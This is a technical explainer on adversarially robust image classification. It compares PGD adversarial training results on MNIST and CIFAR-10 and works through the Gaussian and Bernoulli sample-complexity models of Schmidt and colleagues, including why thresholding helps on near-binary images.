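# Training data and decision boundaries in adversarially robust image classification: MNIST compared with CIFAR-10

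## The two datasets and the gap in robust accuracy between them

An adversarially robust image classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the picture. An image classifier takes in an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "seven" or "frog". Neural networks do this very well on ordinary images, but a change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to switch the label. Much of the research on this weakness uses two small public collections of labelled images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the same defence has worked far better on MNIST. In 2017 it produced a network that classified about nine in ten MNIST images correctly under attack, compared with fewer than half on CIFAR-10.

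### The images

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 0 to 9, written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). Each pixel holds one brightness value, so an image is a list of 784 numbers. The original scans were black and white, and grey appeared only when the compilers resized each digit to fit a 20-by-20 box, which softened the edges of the pen strokes. Most pixels are therefore black, white or close to one of them, which explains a good part of the gap in robust accuracy between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

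CIFAR-10 contains small colour images in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. It has 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Fur, sky and water appear in intermediate shades, so the images lack MNIST's near-binary structure.

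MNIST's training set is slightly larger than CIFAR-10's, and its digits are easier to classify. Even a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values, gets 88% of MNIST's test digits right. Modern networks nearly solve both tasks on unmodified images. The lowest MNIST error rate among the results LeCun and colleagues collected is 0.23%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10.

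### Measuring a small change

An adversarial example is an input changed, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a simple one-step attack on the test images reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

A "stated limit" requires a measure of distance between images, and three are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an adversary shifts all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.3, the ℓ2 distance is 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, and the ℓ1 distance is 235.2. If the adversary shifts only one pixel by 0.3, all three distances are 0.3. An ℓ∞ limit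 thus lets an adversary change every pixel, provided no pixel changes by more than the limit. The experiments discussed here mostly use ℓ∞.

The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the adversary may make. Its value depends on the pixel scale, and the literature uses two. MNIST papers usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and set ε = 0.3. CIFAR-10 papers often keep the image files' scale of 0 to 255 and set ε = 8, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the MNIST scale.

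Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed change. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, write the two corresponding error rates for a classifier f, an image x with true label y, and the set B(x) of allowed versions of x:

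$$\text{standard error} = \Pr[f(x) \neq y], \qquad \text{robust error} = \Pr[\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \neq y].$$

Robust accuracy is a strict standard. A picture of a frog counts as a failure if the network mislabels even one of its allowed versions.

Nobody can try all the versions, so experimenters run an attack and count the images on which it fails. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues launched a public contest, the *MNIST challenge*, in which outsiders attacked a network trained in the same way as their robust MNIST network but from a different random start. The organisers' own best attack left it with 89.62% accuracy in November 2017, and by August 2021 the best submission had lowered that to 88.00%. The first estimate was therefore slightly too high,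 but it held up much better than most early claims about defences.

Two more terms belong to learning rather than to attacks. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated error. If a method needs 1,000 labelled digits to get below 5% standard error and 20,000 to get below 5% robust error, then those are its two sample complexities, and the second is twenty times the first. (The numbers are invented.)

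A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier's answer switches from one class to another. If images had only two pixels, each could be drawn as a dot, and the boundary would be a line or curve between the dots of one class and those of the other. An ℓ∞ adversary can move each dot anywhere within a square around it. A straight line may separate all the dots but still cut through the corners of some squares, and the points in those cut-off corners are adversarial examples. A robust boundary has to bend around whole squares. Mądry and colleagues use this picture to argue that a robust classifier may need a more complicated boundary than one that is only accurate on the original images.

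### Training against an attack

The defence in the 2017 experiments was adversarial training: train the network on the worst version of each image that an attack can find. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss L small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts an adversary inside that problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

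In the innermost term, the adversary picks the change δ, no larger than ε in any pixel, that most increases the loss on the image x. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images and their labels, and training looks for the parameters that minimize the average. In practice the average is taken over the training set because the full distribution of images is unavailable, and this substitution causes problems on CIFAR-10.

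The inner maximum has no closed form for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the image.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
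4. If a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the allowed region and sgn for the sign of each entry, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right).$$

With ε = 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.40 can end anywhere between 0.10 and 0.70, and a step that takes it to 0.705 is cut back to 0.70. The MNIST experiments used 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with pixels on the 0 to 255 scale, training used 7 steps of size 2 and the hardest test used 20 steps.

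The training procedure updates the parameters on the perturbed image from PGD just as it would on an ordinary image. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient at the point of highest loss is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because standard networks are not smooth in the required sense and PGD finds the worst point only approximately, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

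The repeated steps matter because a network can adapt to a one-step attack and remain vulnerable to a stronger one. A CIFAR-10 network trained against the one-step attack classified 95.1% of test images correctly under that attack but 0.0% under PGD. To check whether an even stronger attack could do the same to a PGD-trained network, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The researchers concede that an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist, but the contest results above are reassuring, at least for MNIST.

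### The 2017 results

With this method Mądry and colleagues got the following figures, each under the strongest attack they tried with full access to the network.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ε as published | 0.3 (pixels 0 to 1) | 8 (pixels 0 to 255) |
| ε with pixels from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | about 0.031 |
| Standard accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, a real improvement but still far below the 89.3% reached on MNIST. It also lowered accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images by about eight points from the 95.2% achieved with ordinary training, while standard accuracy on MNIST barely fell.

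A weak adversary cannot explain the high MNIST score, because the MNIST adversary was allowed much larger changes than the CIFAR-10 one. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 on both datasets, it could change each pixel by almost ten times as much. The largest allowed change in Euclidean length was about 8.4 on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, nearly a fivefold difference, even though a CIFAR-10 image has four times as many values to alter. The MNIST limit per pixel, ε = 0.3, is also more than halfway to 0.5, beyond which an adversary can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle that no classifier could label. These larger changes do not make MNIST the harder task overall, because difficulty depends on the size of the allowed change relative to the distance between classes, and the contrast between black ink and white paper leaves plenty of room.

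Network size was another possible explanation for the gap. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks worked fine with ordinary training. Larger networks did better. It was reasonable to hope that CIFAR-10 only needed a bigger network, as the 2017 paper says.

Schmidt and colleagues looked at where the accuracy was going missing. They followed three curves during adversarial training: robust accuracy on the training images, robust accuracy on the test images, and standard accuracy on the test images. On MNIST the two robust curves stayed close together and the network finished at around 90% on the test set. On CIFAR-10 they came apart. The network fitted the training set almost perfectly even against the adversary, yet it got only 47% of test images right under attack, about 50 percentage points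 lower. Its standard accuracy on test images was about 87%. (The paper's text calls this last figure an error rate, plainly a slip.)

The robust generalisation gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and robust accuracy on test images. It was very small on MNIST and about 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the optimisation had worked, and the network was large enough to fit its decision boundary around the perturbed versions of nearly all 50,000 training images. A bigger network might still have generalised better, but insufficient capacity to fit the training data was no longer a good explanation for the gap. The network had not merely memorised its training images either, since it could classify most new, unperturbed images correctly, but its robustness did not carry over to new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization*, notes from a lecture that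 Mądry gave in spring 2018, Lala, Sheng and Bepler (2018) ask why only MNIST keeps the benefit of adversarial training at test time when the training succeeds on the training images of both datasets.

These figures are historical, and the CIFAR-10 ones have since improved a great deal. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests published defences with a standard set of attacks, the 2017 CIFAR-10 network scores 44.04%, slightly below its original result. The top entry in April 2026, a network trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, scored 73.71%. Bunzel reports 75.28% for another model on the leaderboard, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under a stronger attack. The 98 robust models in Bunzel's count average only 53.44%. Even the top entry is well below the accuracy a small network achieved on MNIST in 2017 against a much larger ε.

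Schmidt and colleagues explain the gap with a separate account of each dataset. They proved that in a simple two-class toy distribution, robust classification takes far more training examples than ordinary classification, whatever the learning algorithm, and they suggest that CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs may be too few for a similar reason. MNIST's pixels are nearly binary, so a classifier that first sets each pixel to one of two values can remove the adversary's changes and avoid needing the extra data, which a linear boundary cannot do.

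## Why robust classification can need more data: the Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness requires extra data in a toy distribution made up of two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier that is almost always right on unmodified points, but the number of examples needed to withstand an ℓ∞ adversary grows with the number of coordinates.

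### Two clouds of points

Each example is a list x of d numbers (think of them as pixel values) with a label y that is +1 or −1. A fair coin decides the label, and then

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim N(0, I).$$

Class +1 is centred at θ and class −1 at −θ. The term σg adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The learner has to estimate θ from examples.

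Schmidt and colleagues give θ the length √d, which is the length of a vector whose entries are all +1 or −1, so a typical coordinate has a signal of about 1. They let σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4). With d = 10,000 and σ equal to d^(1/4), the noise in each coordinate is 10 times the signal, so a single coordinate is almost useless for identifying the class. Someone who knew θ could still identify the class almost always by combining all the coordinates in the weighted sum θ·x, where the signal adds up to d = 10,000 and the noise only to σ√d = 1,000.

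### The three theorems

A linear classifier with weights w outputs the sign of the weighted sum, f(x) = sign(w·x). Schmidt and colleagues consider one trained on a single example (x, y), with weights w = yx. Their Theorem 4 shows that if σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), this classifier has a standard error of at most 1% with high probability over the training example.

It may seem odd that so noisy an example works as a set of weights. Write the weights as θ + σg, and a new example multiplied by its own label as θ + σg′. The classifier is right when the product of the two is positive, and the product is

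$$(\theta + \sigma g)\cdot(\theta + \sigma g') = d + \sigma\,\theta\cdot(g + g') + \sigma^2\, g\cdot g'.$$

The middle term is typically about σ√d, far below d. The last term is a sum of d products with random signs, so most of it cancels and about σ²√d remains. If σ = c·d^(1/4), this equals c²d, which is well below the signal d when c is small enough. This one-example learner can therefore tolerate noise of order d^(1/4) at most. Schmidt and colleagues chose this regime so that the standard sample complexity is one and any extra data that robustness requires is easy to see.

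Theorem 5 gives a number of examples that is enough for robustness. The learner averages its n examples, each multiplied by its label:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i.$$

For ε up to 1/4, the robust error is at most 1% with high probability once the number of training examples n reaches a constant times ε²√d. When ε is at most ¼·d^(−1/4), one example is still enough.

Theorem 6 gives a number that is too small for every learning algorithm. Here the entries of θ come from a standard bell curve, which makes its length close to √d. If n is at most a constant times ε²√d / log d, then the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least

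$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right).$$

That is practically useless, because a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is robustly right half the time.

The two bounds differ only by constants and the factor log d. If ε stays fixed and d grows 10,000-fold, standard classification still needs one example, while robust classification needs roughly 100 times as many as before, up to the logarithmic factor. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, still cites this gap of order √d / log d. The gap is a property of this distribution and others like it. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness adds at most a constant factor to guarantees that must hold for every distribution.

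### What an adversary can do to a weighted sum

For a linear classifier the effect of an ℓ∞ adversary has an exact formula. The classifier labels x correctly when y(w·x) is positive, so call that number the score. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. The adversary may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε, and does the most damage by pushing every coordinate to its limit against the sign of its weight:

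$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w_i).$$

Coordinate i then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and the total loss is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1.$$

For example, with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the adversary lowers the score by 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 for any input. A point stays correctly classified under every allowed change exactly when its score exceeds ε‖w‖₁.

In the Gaussian model the score follows a bell curve with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. The robust error is therefore

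$$\bar\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta - \varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state the formula for a wide class of adversaries, with a different norm in place of the ℓ1 norm for each.

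The extra data cost comes from the term ‖w‖₁. Averaging n examples gives the weights

$$w = \theta + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\, g,$$

that is, the true mean plus estimation noise. In w·θ the noise mostly cancels, since it is as often positive as negative, and w·θ stays close to d. In ‖w‖₁ it cannot cancel, because the sum is over absolute values. A weight that ought to be 1 but comes out as −4 through bad luck adds 4 to the adversary's budget.

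The noise in an unmodified test point is unrelated to the errors in the weights, so those errors do little harm. But the adversary chooses its perturbation based on the sign of every weight, including weights that are pure noise.

This also gives a quick way to see where ε²√d comes from. When the noise in the weights is large compared with the signal, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the adversary takes off about 0.8εdσ/√n from a score of about d. The score stays positive only if

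$$n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

Since σ² is of order √d, this is the requirement in Theorem 5 up to a constant.

### An example with as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image

Suppose d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 3.72 (half of d^(1/4)). Suppose also that ε = 0.5, so the adversary can cancel half the signal in each coordinate. This ε is in the model's units, which are unrelated to the pixel scale on which CIFAR-10 experiments use ε = 8/255.

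A robust classifier exists in this model. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the average score would be 3,072 with a standard deviation of 206. The adversary would lower the average by 0.5 × 3,072 = 1,536, leaving 1,536, which is still more than seven standard deviations above zero. Any failure described below is therefore due to a lack of data.

If the learner uses a single example as its weights, the average score is still about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 3.72 × 213.5 = 794. Zero is 3.87 standard deviations below the average, so the standard classification error is about 0.005%. But the weights are mostly noise, which raises their average absolute size from the true value of 1 to 3.07. The adversary can therefore lower the score by 0.5 × 3,072 × 3.07 = 4,723, which is more than the average score. This brings the average down to −1,651, about two standard deviations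 below zero, and the robust error is 98%.

Repeating the calculation for other values of n shows that more examples shrink the weights towards their true size. The average score before the attack is about 3,072 in every row.

| Examples | Average absolute weight | Taken off by the adversary | Standard deviation of the score | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07 | 4,723 | 794 | 0.005% | 98% |
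| 2 | 2.25 | 3,454 | 580 | under 0.0001% | 74% |
| 4 | 1.69 | 2,601 | 435 | under 0.0001% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1,933 | 318 | under 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| θ known exactly | 1.00 | 1,536 | 206 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

The explicit constants that Schmidt and colleagues give for Theorem 5 do not cover this case because they assume much less noise (σ at most d^(1/4)/32) and a smaller ε, but the direct calculation needs neither assumption. With one example, the classifier has nearly perfect standard accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, a more extreme version of what adversarial training produced on CIFAR-10. The additional examples here only average the noise out of the weights, which does not require labels, as Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*.

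Averaging, however, is not always the right way to learn a robust classifier. As n grows, the averaged weights approach θ, which is the best choice for unmodified points. The best robust weights are zero in every coordinate whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value, because the adversary can cancel that mean. In the other coordinates, they equal the mean moved toward zero by ε. In the example, all coordinates of θ have the same size, so both sets of weights point in the same direction.

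In general they do not. Dan and colleagues ran a 50-dimensional simulation with up to 12,800 examples, and the robust error of plain averaging levelled off above the optimum. They also give two distributions with the same standard error but very different robust errors, both with θ of length 6 and ε = 6/√d. In one, the signal is spread evenly over all d coordinates, so the adversary can erase it and no classifier can do better than chance. In the other, the signal is all in one coordinate, and the adversary has little effect when d is large. The model of Schmidt and colleagues spreads its signal thinly over many coordinates, which favours an ℓ∞ adversary.

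### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

The calculation so far covers one kind of classifier. A cleverer learner, perhaps a large neural network, might get more out of the same few examples. Theorem 11 of Schmidt and colleagues, from which Theorem 6 follows, limits what any learner can do. When the entries of θ come from a standard bell curve, the expected robust error after n examples is at least

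$$\frac{1}{2}\,\Pr\left[\sqrt{\frac{n}{\sigma^2 + n}}\;\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\right], \qquad v \sim N(0, I),$$

where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the d entries of v.

The proof starts from what the training examples reveal about θ. Multiply each example by its label, and let z̄ be the average of the results. By Bayes' rule, someone who has seen the examples should believe that θ follows a bell curve centred on

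$$\mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + n}\,\bar z,$$

with variance σ²/(σ² + n) in each coordinate. This is the sample average pulled towards zero, and the pull is strong when n is much smaller than σ². With one example and σ = 3.72, the factor in front of z̄ is only 1/14.8.

The position of a new test point is uncertain because θ is uncertain and because the point has its own noise. Both uncertainties are Gaussian, so their sum is too. Given the training data, a point of class +1 therefore follows a spherical Gaussian distribution centred on μ, and a point of class −1 follows one of the same shape centred on −μ. The data contain no other information that helps to tell the classes apart.

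Now suppose that no coordinate of μ is larger than ε in absolute value. The adversary can then subtract μ from every point of class +1 and add μ to every point of class −1. Both clouds are now centred on zero, and since they have the same shape, they coincide.

Whatever the classifier is, it divides the space into a region A₊, where it answers +1, and a region A₋, where it answers −1. After the shift, it gets a point of class +1 wrong with the probability P₀(A₋) that the common cloud assigns to A₋, and a point of class −1 wrong with probability P₀(A₊). The classes are equally common, so the error is

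$$\tfrac{1}{2}P_0(A_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P_0(A_+) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The two regions cover the whole space without overlapping, so their probabilities must add up to one however the boundary between them runs.

It remains to find how often μ is small enough for this attack. Before anyone sees the data, each coordinate of μ follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance n/(σ² + n). Half the probability that all of them stay within ε is the bound in Theorem 11. To get from there to Theorem 6, Schmidt and colleagues use the fact that the largest of d standard normal variables stays below 2√(2 log d) with probability at least 1 − 1/d. The attack therefore works with at least that probability whenever

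$$n \le \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\log d},$$

and with σ² of order √d this is the condition in Theorem 6.

The proof treats the classifier only as a division of space into two regions. It makes no assumptions about whether the boundary is a plane or comes from a deep network, or about how much computing time was used to find it, so a bigger model or a better training method cannot get around the bound. The learner can learn about θ only from the data, and when the attack works, the data do not contain enough information about θ.

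The adversary also does not need access to the classifier. The shift μ depends only on the training examples and is the same for every test point of a class. It therefore gives two models trained on the same examples an error of one half each, even if their training methods are entirely different. Similarly, a perturbation computed for one real network often makes another misclassify. Because the attack moves a whole class at once, the bound also covers a case with no adversary at test time, in which the class means have drifted by up to ε per coordinate since training.

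### The bound at realistic sizes

Theorem 11 holds for every d, but it does not always give a useful number. With the earlier values d = 3,072, σ = 3.72 and ε = 0.5, and the entries of θ now drawn from a bell curve as the theorem requires, the square root in the formula is 0.26 after one example. The attack in the proof then works only if all 3,072 entries of v lie within 0.5/0.26 = 1.93 of zero. Each entry does so with a probability of 94.6%, but the probability that all of them do is below 10⁻⁷⁰. The simplified condition n ≤ ε²σ²/(8 log d) becomes n ≤ 0.05, which is not met even with a single example.

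In this example, the theorem for all algorithms gives a practically uninformative lower bound on the robust error at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The bound becomes informative at larger d. If σ stays at half of d^(1/4) and ε at 0.5, the bound after one training example is about 23% at d = 100,000 and about 49% at d = 200,000.

The weakness comes partly from the proof, in which the attack has to cancel μ completely, so one large coordinate out of thousands is enough to stop it. A real adversary would cancel as much of μ as possible and rely on noise to hide the rest. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, derived the lowest robust error that any learner can reach in this model against such an adversary. They remark that the earlier bound "essentially ignores the random noise".

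At d = 3,072, μ has a length of about 14.4 after one example, enough for an error of about 0.01% without an adversary. The adversary reduces each coordinate by up to 0.5, which leaves a length of only about 1.7, against noise of 3.7. The formula from Bhagoji and colleagues then gives a robust error of about one third for the best possible learner, and still about 10% after two examples.

At this size, every algorithm therefore needs more data for robust accuracy, but only a few examples where one was enough for standard accuracy. That difference is far too small to explain why 50,000 photographs might be too few. For CIFAR-10, the model provides a mechanism and a rate at which the data requirement grows with d, but its sample counts are not forecasts.

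### From the model to photographs

Schmidt and colleagues argue that any more complicated distribution that can "simulate" the Gaussian model inherits its hardness, but they do not show that CIFAR-10 is such a distribution. Experiments are needed to determine whether robust accuracy on real images requires more data, and they also trained networks on subsets of real datasets to examine this.

They name two ways photographs might escape the bound. One is that the noise in real data may be much smaller relative to the signal than in the model. The required number of examples grows with σ², so less noise can greatly reduce it. In the worked example with entries of ±1, halving σ from 3.72 to 1.86 lowers the robust error after a single example from 98% to about 1.5%. The size of the effect for CIFAR-10 is a guess, because its classes are not spherical clouds around two opposite points and so have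 no σ to measure directly.

Prior knowledge is the other way to avoid the lower bound. The bound is an average over all the values θ might take, so an algorithm could fail for most of them and still work for the ones that resemble photographs without contradicting it. In an extreme case, suppose the learner in the worked example knew in advance that θ was one of ten listed vectors with unrelated random signs. One training example would almost certainly be enough to identify the right vector, and the learner could then use it as its weights and have practically no robust error.

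Neural networks for images already contain some knowledge of this sort. Convolutional layers, for example, apply the same small filter at every position, on the assumption that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in the image. The usual advice is to build in as little as possible beyond that and let the network learn the rest from data. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that following this advice may make networks less robust, and that building in more knowledge of the data could partly make up for a shortage of training examples.

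## Why thresholding removes the extra cost: the Bernoulli model

We know before training that nearly every pixel in an MNIST image is black or white. Schmidt and colleagues built a second toy distribution, the Bernoulli model, around this fact. As in the first, one training example is enough for standard accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, however, needs no extra examples to be robust.

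### Noisy copies of two opposite corners

In the Bernoulli model an example is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1 (white or black, say). Such a list is a corner of a d-dimensional hypercube. The corner θ represents class +1, and the opposite corner −θ, with every pixel reversed, represents class −1. A fair coin decides the label y, and then each coordinate independently comes out as

$$x_i = \begin{cases} \;\;\,y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 + \tau \\ -y\,\theta_i & \text{with probability } 1/2 - \tau. \end{cases}$$

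The parameter τ measures how strongly each pixel depends on the class. At τ = 0.25, three quarters of the pixels match the class corner on average, and at τ = 0 the image is pure noise.

Schmidt and colleagues based the model's two-valued pixels on MNIST. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) had already called MNIST images "essentially binary". The model has little else in common with MNIST, where handwritten sevens differ in slant and position and neighbouring pixels tend to have the same colour. The model has one template per class and independent errors in each pixel, so a sample from it would look like television static over a faint pattern.

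### One example for standard accuracy, many for a robust linear rule

Theorem 8 is the Bernoulli model's counterpart to the one-example result for the Gaussian model. The learner takes a single example and uses w = yx as its weights. If τ is at least a certain constant times d^(−1/4), this linear classifier has a standard classification error of at most 1% with high probability.

To see where d^(−1/4) comes from, multiply the training example and a new example by their labels and compare them pixel by pixel. A pixel agrees if it is right in both examples or wrong in both, which has probability

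$$\left(\tfrac12 + \tau\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12 - \tau\right)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\tau^2.$$

The score y(w·x) therefore averages 4τ²d, with noise of about √d. The average is well above the noise when τ is large enough compared with d^(−1/4). Here 1/τ plays the role of σ in the Gaussian model, and both are of order d^(1/4).

Theorem 9 covers robustness for linear classifiers. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ at random from the corners of the hypercube, set τ to a constant times d^(−1/4), and consider any ε below 3τ. For any γ between 0 and 1/2, a learner that outputs a linear classifier has an expected robust error of at least 1/2 − γ if

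$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2 d}{\log(d/\gamma)}.$$

The proof bounds how confidently a learner can infer any single entry of θ. A few examples give only slight evidence about whether the entry for a given pixel is +1 or −1. So whatever weights w the learner picks, the expected score is small compared with ‖w‖₁, and an ℓ∞ adversary can lower the score of any linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁.

The requirement of order ε²d / log d is √d times the Gaussian model's ε²√d / log d at the same ε, but the values of ε that matter are smaller in the Bernoulli model. A linear classifier there can only withstand an ε of order τ, or d^(−1/4). For such an ε, ε² is of order 1/√d, so the requirement is about √d / log d examples, the same as in the Gaussian model with ε fixed.

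### Where more data stops helping

The average score of a linear classifier with weights w is 2τ(w·θ), which is at most 2τ‖w‖₁. The adversary lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. Once ε exceeds 2τ, the average score after the attack is negative for every choice of weights, even if the learner knows θ exactly.

A negative average does not guarantee a high error rate, because a classifier could be slightly right most of the time and badly wrong occasionally. Schmidt and colleagues prove, however, that at 3τ every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6. Their argument amounts to treating each pixel as a mixture. With probability 2τ the pixel is certain to match its class corner, and otherwise it is a fair coin flip, which gives the required overall match probability of 1/2 + τ.

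- The certain pixels contribute 2τ‖w‖₁ to the score on average, at most. They cannot be negative, so by Markov's inequality they contribute less than 3τ‖w‖₁ at least a third of the time.
- The coin flips are symmetric around zero, so they add nothing or subtract something at least half the time, whatever the certain pixels do.

At least one point in six therefore has a score of at most 3τ‖w‖₁, and an adversary with ε above 3τ can flip its classification. Weights with the wrong sign only lower the score. This argument does not depend on the training set, so collecting more examples cannot help.

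### The threshold

The remedy is to replace each pixel by +1 if it is zero or above and by −1 otherwise:

$$T(x)_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_i \ge 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } x_i < 0. \end{cases}$$

Theorem 10 applies the one-example weights to T(x) instead of x. With high probability, the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. An adversary with ε < 1 can lower a white pixel from 1 only to a value above 0, and can raise a black pixel from −1 only to a value below 0, so T restores the original values. The linear rule therefore receives the same image as it would without an attack, and the robust error equals the standard error.

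This is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound, which depends on the adversary making the two classes coincide. Two different corners of the hypercube differ by 2 in at least one coordinate, so if every pixel moves by less than 1, an altered image has only one possible original. At ε = 1, the original can no longer be recovered, because the adversary can set every pixel to 0.

The learner in Theorem 10 learns its weights from one labelled example, but the position of the cut-off is given in advance. It is set at zero because pixels are already known to take two values, with zero halfway between them.

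### A tilted plane and a staircase

An example with three pixels shows how the two decision boundaries differ. Let θ = (1, 1, 1) and use θ as the weights. The linear classifier outputs +1 when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is positive, so its boundary is a plane tilted equally towards all three axes. The thresholded classifier outputs +1 when at least two of the three pixels are positive. The two classifiers give the same output on the eight corners of the cube, which are the only images the model can produce.

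The linear and thresholded classifiers can give different answers away from the corners. Both assign the image (1, 1, −1) to class +1. An adversary who lowers every pixel by 0.4 gets (0.6, 0.6, −1.4). The sum is now −0.2, so the linear classifier changes its answer. The thresholded classifier does not, because the signs are still plus, plus and minus. Its boundary consists of flat pieces of the planes x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, joined at right angles. The plane x₁ = 0 is part of the boundary where the other two pixels have opposite signs, because the sign of x₁ determines the class only there. To reach the boundary from a corner, the adversary must move at least one pixel from 1 or −1 to 0.

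With more pixels the contrast grows. The ℓ∞ distance from a point x to the plane w·x = 0 is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

With θ as the weights, a typical score is 2τd and ‖w‖₁ is d, so a typical image is 2τ away from the plane. In the setting of the theorems, τ shrinks as d grows, so the plane gets closer to the data. The thresholded boundary stays at least 1 away, regardless of the number of pixels.

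Goodfellow and colleagues had already attributed adversarial examples to many tiny pixel changes adding up in a weighted sum. They also pointed out that a linear model cannot be constant around each training point and still give different outputs at different points. Thresholding makes this possible because the model's output is then constant around each corner of the hypercube and changes only at the thresholds.

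### An example with as many pixels as an MNIST image

When d = 784 and τ = 0.25, the one-example guarantee applies, because the explicit version of Theorem 8 requires τ to be at least 0.233 for this d.

When the weights are θ, the average score is 2τd = 392, with a standard deviation of 24.2. The adversary reduces the score by 784ε. If the weights are instead a single typical training example, a quarter of them have the wrong sign and the average score drops to 196. The adversary still reduces the score by 784ε, because every weight is +1 or −1.

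Pixels in the model range from −1 to 1, twice the width of MNIST's 0 to 1 range, so a radius of ε in the model is equivalent to ε/2 on MNIST. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 is therefore 0.6 in the model.

| ε, pixels −1 to 1 | ε, pixels 0 to 1 | Taken off the linear score | Robust error: linear, θ known | Robust error: linear, one example | Robust error: threshold, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
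| 0.2 | 0.10 | 157 | under 0.0001% | 5% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 235 | under 0.0001% | 95% | under 0.0001% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 314 | 0.07% | over 99.99% | under 0.0001% |
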